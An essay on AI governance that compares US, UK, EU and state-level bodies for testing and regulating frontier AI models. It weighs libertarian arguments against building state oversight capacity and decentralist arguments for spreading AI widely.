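# Does withholding government AI capacity leave power with private developers?

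## What governments and AI developers can each do now

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to set up offices that test those models, and legislators are arguing over how much power the offices should have. Some people oppose building them up at all, because whoever wins a future election will take over their staff, computers and legal powers, and a government bent on censoring or spying on its citizens could use them to do so.

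Others answer that when government declines to hold the power, it stays with company executives whom the public did not choose and cannot remove. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust chief at the Justice Department, make this argument in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They consider the concentration of AI decisions in a few hands a more immediate danger than machines escaping human control.

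### The decisions that companies make

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest cases. Meta, SpaceX's AI division, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Z.ai compete with them.

A developer chooses how much computing power to use for a new model, what data to train it on and which abilities to prioritize, and in the United States it can start training without anyone's approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs and share their safety measures. President Trump rescinded the order, which ended the federal government's right to that information.

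Developers also decide how to release their models. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept it off general sale, gave access to selected operators of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them fix their systems. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator could have required these precautions and no government could have prevented a general release. Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it, as DeepSeek did in January 2025. Once the weights are public, even the developer cannot recall the model.

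A company that limits access also decides who gets it, and public bodies may have to wait. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

Developers write the rules for what a model will refuse to do and train the model to follow them, with uneven results. In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested about 30 frontier models on it. Models often identified a question as risky and answered it anyway, and they did not refuse more often when the danger was high and the benefit low, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). How easily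 a chemistry novice can get help therefore depends a good deal on which company's model they use.

### Knowledge, legal authority and older powers

People who argue about "state capacity" in AI often conflate things that a government can have separately. Here, state AI capacity means the staff, expertise, computing power and access to information that a government has for understanding and overseeing advanced AI. Most of this is a matter of knowing what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and what the next model will probably be able to do.

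Governments need money to test AI models well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that a model's measured hacking ability depends on how much computing power the testers use, and that low-budget tests may understate the danger (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A poorly funded office therefore learns less and errs towards thinking models safer than they are. IFP estimates that a US testing office would also have to pay its technical staff about $195,000 a year on average, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and its senior researchers more than that scale allows.

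Legal authority is a power given by law, with stated conditions. The two most important powers for AI are to demand information, such as a report on a dangerous incident, and to block a model's release. A legislature can grant either or both, even to an office that doesn't know how to use them.

Governments also have coercive powers that they acquired for other reasons. They buy a great deal of software and can attach conditions to a contract or stop buying. They control exports. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before a technology goes abroad, a power it has long used to keep advanced chips from China and used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Governments also have emergency statutes. Biden's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Just Security's article, published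 before the order against Anthropic, claimed that no government could have stopped the company. That claim now looks too strong, because the US government could use existing laws even though it had none written for the purpose.

How officials may use a power matters as much as where it comes from. Discretionary power is power that officials can use without published standards or effective review. Export control comes close to it, because Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also gives officials some discretion of this kind. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes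 a "covered frontier model". Because the process is classified and the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments, a developer that disagrees with its result has little basis for challenging it.

Advocates of government AI capacity do not always separate expertise from legal power. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) urges governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well later, and the preparations it recommends include expert institutions, access to information and flexible legal authorities. Its main argument is that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting sound powers takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late. That argument is strongest for expertise, which a legislature cannot create by passing a law. A frightened legislature can pass a power to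 block models within weeks. Winter and Bullock would reply that a power drafted that way, for officials who know little, is likely to be harsh and badly aimed, and they are probably right. Even so, the case for hiring testers early does not automatically justify giving them a veto early.

### Mann's two kinds of state power

In his 1984 essay *The Autonomous Power of the State*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions there. A state can have much of one and little of the other. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked to any subject, but his officials barely touched daily life in most villages. A modern democracy has to go through courts and parliaments before it can do much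 to anyone, but it knows what its citizens earn and takes tax from their wages before they are paid.

A government may be able to evaluate an AI model but not stop it, and Britain is close to this position. Its testers may find that a model gives a novice real help in making a weapon, and they can tell ministers and the developer, but the developer then decides what to do. This is a limited form of infrastructural power, because the government gets information but cannot make binding decisions, and it gets that information only while companies see some advantage in cooperating. The information can still prompt a fix, give banks and hospitals time to prepare, or help a parliament decide what a law should cover. It is also hard to abuse, though not impossible, since a security service that learns how well a model breaks into computers may want to use what it has learned.

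A government that can stop a model but cannot evaluate it has despotic power but little capacity to use it well. It must rely on rumour, complaints from rival firms or the developer's own account, so it will sometimes stop harmless models and let dangerous ones through. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an order was made for safety or to punish a company, because there is no finding for a court or a journalist to check.

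In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) observes that regulators may hold strong legal powers but have too few qualified staff to use them. Such a regulator tends to do nothing rather than act recklessly. The risk is different when a minister or a president holds the power, because they can sign an order without technical staff.

Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power gives each side an argument against the other. Opponents of oversight can say that infrastructural power is what they fear, because it would let a bad government do in every village what the emperor could do only at court. Supporters of oversight can say that a government without infrastructural power keeps its despotic powers and uses them without good information.

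### The United States: a testing office without powers

The main American office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick redirected it towards national security and foreign competition in June 2025. Its official name changed in the second half of 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

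According to NIST, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST lists no power to require developers to hand over a model or to block its release, so the center depends on developers for what it can learn.

CAISI also has very little money. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP puts the budget nearer $15 million by counting one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, close to what IFP thinks a bare-bones center needs. IFP estimates that a center able to do everything the administration's own AI Action Plan assigns to it would cost about $84 million a year. IFP is lobbying for that larger figure, but it lists the costs by task, and the funding gap would still be wide if any one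 of its estimates were much too high. Contractors do some of the work. Scale built the DualChem test under a joint research agreement with CAISI, in which the government chose chemistry as the subject and the company designed the questions.

CAISI's independence is less secure than it was a year ago. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that the center's director lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026 and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a more formal plan for three senior CAISI officials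 to answer to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury the center's findings, while some supporters think closeness to the president might bring it more money.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. In June, after press reports that the center had been ordered to stop, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, protested that outside researchers and AI companies build on its published work. The same month, a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can change CAISI's name, leadership and tasks at will. The center gives the state some AI capacity, but it is hardly oversight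 machinery, if that means a lasting institution with both capacity and legal authority.

Other parts of the executive branch make demands of developers without going through CAISI. In October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told the companies to report incidents in which their systems misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). No federal statute requires either step. Three bills before Congress would give the Commerce Department legal power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but none has passed.

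### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-equipped public testing body. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says in its annual report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. The Associated Press puts the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

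Much of the AI Security Institute's expertise comes from the companies it studies. It lists a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its interim director was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Hiring from developers is about the only way to assemble such a staff quickly, and it gives the institute technical credibility with them. But the institute's access depends on voluntary agreements, and a developer that declined to share its next model would break no British law.

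The European Union started with law instead. Its AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose models in the EU market, and heavier ones on models that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of those models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

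On paper, the EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can obtain information about a model, demand changes and block its sale. In practice, the AI Act requires no approval before release, so the Office acts on models that are already on sale. An order in Europe neither removes a model from other markets nor erases copies of published weights. As Just Security points out, neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how much a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction, so the company initially decides what is safe enough. If the Office disagrees, it has to defend its judgment before the EU's courts, and it has a modest number of testers to support its case. The Commission put the Office's entire staff, including lawyers and administrators, at a little over 125 in 2025.

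### California and New York

Two US states have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers, though Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

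The California and New York laws require companies to disclose information, publicly or to the government. They don't let officials halt a release or require a particular safeguard, and they don't fund a staff that could run its own tests on the scale of the British institute. Both states will therefore know mostly what developers tell them, though developers can now be penalized for false or misleading statements.

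| Body or law | Can it know? | Can it demand? | Can it block? | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Yes, for models that developers share | No | No | $10 million a year, about $15 million with a loan |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Yes, the deepest testing | No, access is by agreement | No | Over 100 technical staff; roughly $80 million a year |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, from documents and its own tests | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, after release and only in the EU | A little over 125 staff in 2025, for the whole AI Act |
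| SB 53 (California) | Mostly what developers report | Yes | No | No testing body of its own |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Mostly what developers report | Yes | No | An office in the state's financial regulator |

### What there is to withhold

"Withholding capacity" from government could mean several different policies. One is withholding legal authority, as the White House proposed in its March 2026 policy framework. The framework discouraged Congress from overseeing frontier development and sought to override state laws that did so. Had Congress followed it in full, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably have been overridden, while the British institute and CAISI could have continued as before. Developers would have kept control over release, and officials could only have observed and objected.

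Withholding knowledge from government happens through budgets and hiring. If CAISI's budget stays at $10 million, the government will depend on what the developer chooses to disclose about each new release. The end of CAISI's publications is a separate problem and in one respect a worse one, because officials still learn the test results but the public, which might want to check the company or the government, does not.

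People who argue against building AI oversight rarely mean the government's older powers, which are the hardest to withhold. Voting down a new agency leaves export controls, federal purchasing and the Defense Production Act in place. To remove those powers, Congress would have to amend the statutes one by one, against the wishes of defence officials who use them for many other purposes. If the United States builds nothing new, developers will keep making the daily decisions about AI, but the president will still be able to overrule them suddenly, with few standards to follow and little knowledge of what the model can do.

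## The libertarian case against building government oversight

Libertarians have the most developed reasons for leaving government without machinery to oversee AI. They took them from economists who wrote about central planning and war in the twentieth century, and writers at several American think tanks now apply them to AI. The case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. State coercion differs in kind from private power. A government can jail, tax and forbid, while a company can only refuse to deal.
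2. Government machinery outlasts the people who built it and passes to successors with other aims.
3. Regulators lack the knowledge to judge a fast-moving technology, because that knowledge lies scattered among the people who build and use it.
4. Therefore the safer course is not to build the machinery.

### Premise 1: state coercion differs in kind from private power

The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) to warn that central economic planning would destroy political freedom. He had no doubt that a multimillionaire who is his neighbour, and perhaps his employer, has far less power over him than the most junior official who wields the state's coercive power and can decide whether and how Hayek may live or work.

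Hayek's reason is that the millionaire is one of many property owners who act independently. None of them can shut a person out of work altogether, so someone who loses a job can look for another. If one person or group controlled all the means of production, they would have complete power over everyone else, and Hayek thought it made no difference whether that control was nominally society's or a dictator's. He also argued that bringing all property together creates a power nobody held before, rather than merely transferring the owners' power to planners.

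Milton Friedman (1961), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, argued that a free market keeps economic power in different hands from political power, so each can offset the other. He asked how people in a socialist country could campaign for capitalism when they all depended on the state for a living. He also thought economic power was easier to spread than political power, because a new millionaire can appear without any existing one losing anything, whereas a country can hardly have two presidents. Friedman didn't think private enterprise was enough to make people free, since Fascist Italy had it too.

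Clyde Wayne Crews applies this reasoning to AI in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design*. AI makes it much cheaper to collect information about people, classify them and predict what they will do. Crews thinks this can be liberating in voluntary transactions, but the government is now acquiring the means to monitor millions of people, which it once lacked, and he expects immense political pressure to use it. He therefore wants to prevent any system of AI governance from being established. *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, a Mises Wire article from the libertarian Mises Institute, criticizes scientists who warn that AI could fall into the hands of "bad actors" for overlooking the state, which it considers to have the worst record of all.

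"Refusing to deal" describes what a developer can do to its customers, but the gravest risks from AI fall largely on other people. If criminals use a model to break into the network of a hospital that never bought anything from the developer, the hospital can't protect itself by switching to a competitor. Friedman's reasoning depends on both sides being free to walk away from an exchange, and the hospital never entered one. He accepted elsewhere that government may act against what he called neighbourhood effects, such as pollution, where people harm others without their agreement. The premise therefore holds fairly well for a company's treatment of its users, but badly for the risks it creates for everyone else.

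Crews would leave those risks to ordinary law, since negligence law applies whether or not a computer is involved. He grants that Americans have arguably neglected liability rules for harmful new technologies. Better rules would help, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents will take more care. But courts usually act after the damage, victims have to show which model contributed to it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company owns.

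The premise has a second weakness when applied to government oversight. The state can already jail, tax and forbid, and a testing office adds nothing to those powers. The surveillance that both articles warn about doesn't depend on such an office either. Mises Wire's own examples involve agencies using companies' products: Palantir provides analytical software to US agencies, Anthropic has joined with Palantir and Amazon to give intelligence and defence agencies access to its models, and Meta is making its models available too. A government can acquire all of this without knowing anything about how safe the models are. Crews recognises the problem, and in the second part of his essay he treats subsidies, procurement and guidance as forms of regulation, which he calls "regulatory dark matter". His position is consistent because he opposes those as well, whereas voting down a testing office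 alone leaves them in place.

Hayek's junior official is dangerous because someone's livelihood depends on the official's discretion. Elsewhere in the book, Hayek separates general rules, which people know in advance, from orders to particular people. He likens the difference to putting up signposts as against commanding people which road to take, and he did not object to general rules. An essay in the Centre for Independent Studies' *Hayek's 'Serfdom' Revisited* points out that he was no minimal-state ideologue and thought that only a strong government could provide some of the things individual liberty needs. By this standard, California's SB 53 looks like a general rule, because it sets out in advance what every large developer must publish and report. The classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" under Trump's June order is closer to the official's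 discretion. The distinction is hard to maintain in AI, though, because when a rule applies to only half a dozen companies, the officials drafting it know exactly which ones it will affect.

### Premise 2: machinery passes to successors

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew in the twentieth century mainly through emergencies, and that it never gave up all the power it had gained in them. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009) divides this process, which Higgs called the ratchet, into five phases. In normal times, rival interests block most of one another's proposals. A crisis then frightens the public into demanding government action, and officials adopt plans that opponents had previously blocked. The new programmes become established and gain defenders. After the crisis, the government shrinks, but only part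 of the way. Normal politics then resumes with a larger government than there would otherwise have been.

Higgs and Twight (1987) explain in *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights* why the retreat is incomplete. By then officials have learned how to run the controls and placate those who complain. Some people have built careers under the new system and want to keep it. The public has also seen that limited controls had not led to tyranny, so it stops listening to those who predicted they would.

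Of the wartime laws that Higgs lists as outlasting the war, the Trading with the Enemy Act lasted especially long. Congress passed it in 1917 to stop Americans dealing with Germany and to take charge of German property in the United States. A little-noticed clause also let the president regulate financial transactions with any foreign country, enemy or not. Officials promised to hold the German property in trust, but in 1918 Congress allowed them to sell it. The following year the official in charge sold about 4,500 German chemical patents for $250,000 to a foundation of which he was president.

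By the end of 1920 the government had scrapped most of its economic controls, as Higgs recounts in an essay reprinted by the American Institute for Economic Research (2001), but the act stayed on the books. In March 1933, days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks, although the United States was at peace. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers*, Congress amended the act on 9 March so that it applied in any national emergency the president declared. Harry Truman declared one over Korea in 1950, and his successors relied on that declaration for embargoes for two decades. Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford also used the act to keep export controls running when Congress let the export statute lapse. The Commerce Department used export controls, now under a newer statute, against Anthropic in June 2026.

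In 1974 a Senate committee published a history of emergency government by Harold Relyea of the Library of Congress. According to its foreword, the country had been in a state of emergency since March 1933. Congress responded in 1977 by restricting the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime, but in the same session it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gave presidents most of the same powers in peacetime emergencies. President Trump later used the new law to impose tariffs on most imports, which the Cato Institute estimates cost the average household about $1,000 in 2025. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law does not give presidents the power to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026).

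Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to stop trade with Germany, and later presidents used it to close banks and impose the Cuban embargo, which nobody was voting on in 1917. The case strongly supports the claim that successors put powers to new uses. It also shows that they can do so by relying on a vague clause that a lawyer remembers when a president needs authority.

But governments do roll back emergency powers. Conscription ended with the armistice in November 1918, and the Food Administration, the Railroad Administration and the War Industries Board were all gone two years later. Higgs and Twight agree that Americans recovered most of their private rights after the First World War. Friedman cites Britain's Labour government, which took office in 1945, issued an order controlling which jobs people could take, hardly enforced it when the public objected, and then repealed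 it. He dated the dismantling of Britain's other economic controls from that repeal. The tariff ruling shows that courts can also limit an inherited power, although importers had paid the duties for months by then.

For AI, it is more useful to compare what survived with what didn't than to count cases on each side. After 1918 most of the bodies with staff and offices closed, while the loosely worded statutes lasted. One exception was the War Finance Corporation, which had steered capital to war industries and then financed exports and farming until the mid-1920s. The pattern still fits Higgs's ranking of what a crisis opportunist most wants, which rises from new staff through new policies, new agencies and new statutes to favourable court decisions.

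CAISI, the American testing office, sits low on that scale because no statute establishes it. Its change of mission under Trump still supports the worry about successors. So far, though, its new leaders have used it to tell the public less, and there is no sign that they have used it to coerce anyone. A law giving officials power to block models would rank much higher, and Higgs's evidence suggests it would remain in force after people had forgotten the debate that produced it.

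The House bill to establish CAISI in law is awkward for both sides, because protecting the office from White House interference would also make it harder to abolish. Higgs would have emergency measures expire within two years, so that supporters have to win approval again in calmer conditions. That limit suits a power to block releases, but it would be a poor fit for a testing office that has to persuade senior researchers to leave OpenAI or Google.

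A government that inherits no power to block AI models can still get it by passing a law or, if it lacks the votes, by interpreting an old statute broadly and waiting for someone to sue. Refusing to build oversight therefore delays a bad government and forces it to act in the open. Those are real benefits, but they don't help much against an official who is happy to stop a model without understanding it.

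### Premise 3: regulators lack the knowledge

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances, and that most of it can't be put into statistics. Prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users around the world economise, though few of them know what happened to the supply. A planner would have to gather all that knowledge, and by then much of it would be out of date.

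The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, from the American Institute for Economic Research, applies the argument to AI. Models change weekly, and developers learn from billions of queries what works and what offends. A company that misjudges its users has to fix the product or lose them, which the article regards as regulation by consent. The article argues that officials face blame when something goes wrong but almost never for being too cautious, so they will forbid too much, and no one will see the drugs and companies that this prevents. It accepts government action when someone uses AI as a weapon of war or modifies it for crime.

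The article's historical precedent is broadcasting, where federal licensing left three networks dominating American television until cable arrived. The article places cable outside the regulator's reach, which isn't quite right, because the Federal Communications Commission claimed authority over cable in the 1960s and held it back for years, largely to protect broadcasters. This history supports the argument better, since it shows a regulator slowing a newcomer. It also involves regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The article suggests the same motive may lie behind Sam Altman's 2023 call for federal licensing of advanced models.

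The article also borrows the idea of "regime uncertainty" from Higgs, who argued that private investment stayed low in the late 1930s because owners could no longer predict the rules they would live under. It suggests that the EU's AI Act, Chinese controls and American state laws are discouraging investment in AI in the same way. Evidence that investment has frozen is hard to find. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute and a critic of government AI, described data centres going up around the world and equipment makers whose share prices had reached record highs because they could not keep up with demand.

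Hayek's argument concerns knowledge that prices can reflect. The price of tin moves because people who need tin have to pay for it. The price of a chatbot subscription does not rise when the model becomes good at breaking into hospital networks, because the hospitals aren't the ones buying it. Knowledge of what the model can do also isn't scattered among millions of users. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it already knew what the model could do, but the banks and utilities at risk did not. Market feedback quickly corrects a model that insults its users, but it is much less effective against one that helps a few of them hurt other people.

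Developers don't fully understand their models either. They discover some abilities late, and outsiders sometimes find them first, which supports Hayek's view that many people should be looking. A government testing office can be one of those looking. It becomes the planner of Hayek's 1945 essay only if it also gets to decide. Even if regulators know too little, that is a poor reason to stop them from learning more.

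Some sceptics of regulation accept this distinction between gathering information and giving orders. Nighohossian criticises a proposed "public option", a government-built model that would compete with private ones. He thinks it would be obsolete before it was finished, and that its choice of trusted sources would depend on who was president. But he grants that government is pretty good at collecting and distributing data.

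In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist and former Energy Department official now at the Hoover Institution, doubts that any government can control AI development worldwide, because researchers publish the methods, anyone can rent the chips, and model weights can cross a border in seconds. He still wants American developers to keep detailed records of what their models can do, how they fared in safety tests and what went wrong, and to open those records to a designated public body. He prefers this to approval before release, which he thinks could not keep up with the technology.

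An agency set up to gather information can end up giving orders, however. Koonin himself likes the idea of examiners who can require a developer to fix a problem, not just keep records, and he warns that documentation duties often turn into bureaucratic labyrinths. Crews would say that officials who learn of a danger will come under pressure to act on it, and that the pressure will outgrow the law's original limits. Britain is the best available test, since its AI Security Institute still can't block the models it examines. But Britain has only a few years' experience, and Higgs would point out that no AI crisis has yet put the arrangement under strain.

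### Conclusion: whether not building is safer

The premises support the conclusion only if people can correct private developers' mistakes afterwards and a state that builds no oversight actually does not intervene.

The first is the idea behind permissionless innovation, a phrase that the policy analyst Adam Thierer has done most to popularise. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies without asking officials first, and that society should deal with most problems as they arise. He allows an exception when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, though critics sometimes treat his position as a rule against any regulation. The burden of proof falls on the person who wants to stop the invention. This is reasonable for most software, where a bad release leads to complaints and a patch, but it works less well for an open-weight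 model, which the developer cannot recall. In either case somebody must be able to examine the evidence, and the exception will rarely apply if only the developer's employees can.

A testing office could also weaken the case for intervention. If a senator claimed that a new model could design a plague, officials who had tested it could say whether that was true. Without testers, the government has no good way to rule out a false alarm.

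Higgs's own theory gives reason to doubt that the state will stay out. He expects the public to demand action in a crisis, which is also when he thinks a president is freest to act. A serious AI accident would probably be such a crisis. Officials without testers or published standards would then use export controls, emergency statutes or a ready-made plan. The economist Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, also expect the state to act, whatever anyone would prefer.

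Higgs can reply that opportunists prepare by drafting powers in calm times. He describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted, and a detailed emergency AI bill drafted in advance could be used in the same way. This is a serious objection to preparing broad powers to seize or block models. It is a much weaker objection to hiring chemists and security researchers to test models, unless the testers are there mainly to justify the powers.

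The libertarian case therefore applies very differently to the three things a government might have. It is strongest against new legal authority to block models, particularly if officials could use it without published standards. That authority is coercive, a statute would make it last, and officials would have to use it on a technology they only partly understand. The case is weaker against legal authority to demand information. Reporting duties cost money and can grow, but the developer still decides whether to release a model.

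The libertarian case barely applies to state AI capacity. Someone who worries about surveillance could reasonably object to giving an intelligence agency detailed knowledge of a model's hacking skills, and the NSA's part in Trump's June order makes that worry concrete. But that objection is about which office holds the knowledge, and is not a reason to keep chemistry tests away from a civilian body in the Commerce Department.

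The premises of the libertarian argument apply best to the government's older powers, since export controls and emergency statutes are coercive and inherited from earlier governments. A libertarian who applied the argument consistently would spend less effort on stopping CAISI and more on narrowing those statutes, as Cato's scholars did when they opposed the tariffs in the courts and in Congress.

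### One developer or many

The premises of the libertarian argument against building oversight all concern the state, so the argument does not depend on how many developers are competing. If one frontier developer pulled so far ahead that the rest gave up, it still could not jail or tax anyone, a future government could still misuse the institutions built to oversee it, and officials would still know less than its engineers.

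Hayek and Friedman would have cared whether many private developers held this power or only one. Hayek thought a millionaire was less threatening than an official because there are other millionaires, and his warning against putting control in a single hand applied to any owner. Friedman thought concentrated power was the basic danger to freedom, and that people should eliminate it where they could and disperse it where they could not. *The Essential Milton Friedman* (Fraser Institute, 2022) sums up why he expected capitalist societies to have a chance of political freedom: "There's always someone else to appeal to." If one dominant developer refused a hospital early access to a model like Mythos, the hospital would have nobody else to ask.

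Crews is less troubled by private concentration. In his view, governments cause coercive monopolies through exclusive franchises and rules that keep competitors out, so the fear of monopoly cannot justify intervention. Hayek also expected private monopolies to be incomplete and short-lived unless the state protected them. That may prove true of AI, and The Daily Economy is right that compliance costs burden small firms most. But Hayek's expectation is a prediction about markets that does not follow from the libertarian premises. Frontier training is expensive enough to keep most firms out even without regulation. A libertarian who wants many developers needs a separate argument for how they will emerge and why spreading such powerful models would be safe.

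## The case for spreading AI widely instead

Decentralists think a handful of AI companies is no safer than a powerful government office. They want so many people and organisations to have capable AI that none can dominate the others, and they expect the holders to check one another. This gives them a reason to believe that spreading powerful models would be safe, and the libertarian case lacks such a reason.

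### Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the decentralist case to a wide audience in *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on 10 August 2026. He expects AI to surpass human ability within a few years. He thinks developers cannot build one system so well behaved that it could look after everybody, as some hope to, because people want incompatible things and any single system would have to favour some of them over others.

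He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more money and skill. Similarly, he argues that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair their own systems.

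Zuckerberg counts companies among the dangers. He thinks the worst outcome for people's control of AI would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos off general sale made the world less safe.

The argument suits Meta. On the day the essay appeared, the company published the weights of a small model and promised a larger one. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points out in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that the essay's policy proposals match Meta's commercial interests, including one that would protect a company's freedom to train its models on the output of a competitor's. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, is similarly cynical about the chip maker Nvidia, which gains when many customers train models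 and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. He still thinks open models may reduce concentration of power. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but people with much less at stake also make it.

### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters, cheap virus tests, open-source vaccines and software mathematically proved to be correct.

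Buterin doesn't think spreading AI is enough. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects wide access to a technology to lead to either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never leaves. Zuckerberg mostly assumes that broad access will favour defenders, while Buterin thinks people have to make that true by building defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, support a similar policy but take a much more sober view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and are sceptical of talk about superintelligence. They want governments to make society resilient, or able to absorb harm and recover, instead of restricting dangerous AI to a few trusted holders. They argue that restriction concentrates power because it works only if there are few developers and someone polices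 them closely. It can also fail all at once if a model leaks. They add that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud, so email filters and browser warnings are better placed than the model to stop the fraud.

All these decentralist positions hold up only if capable AI spreads and stays widespread, defenders gain more from it than attackers, and the people and companies that hold it can keep one another in check.

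### How far behind the open models are

AI capability spreads beyond the companies that create it mainly through open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind.

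The gap is wider in hacking, where it matters more for safety. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

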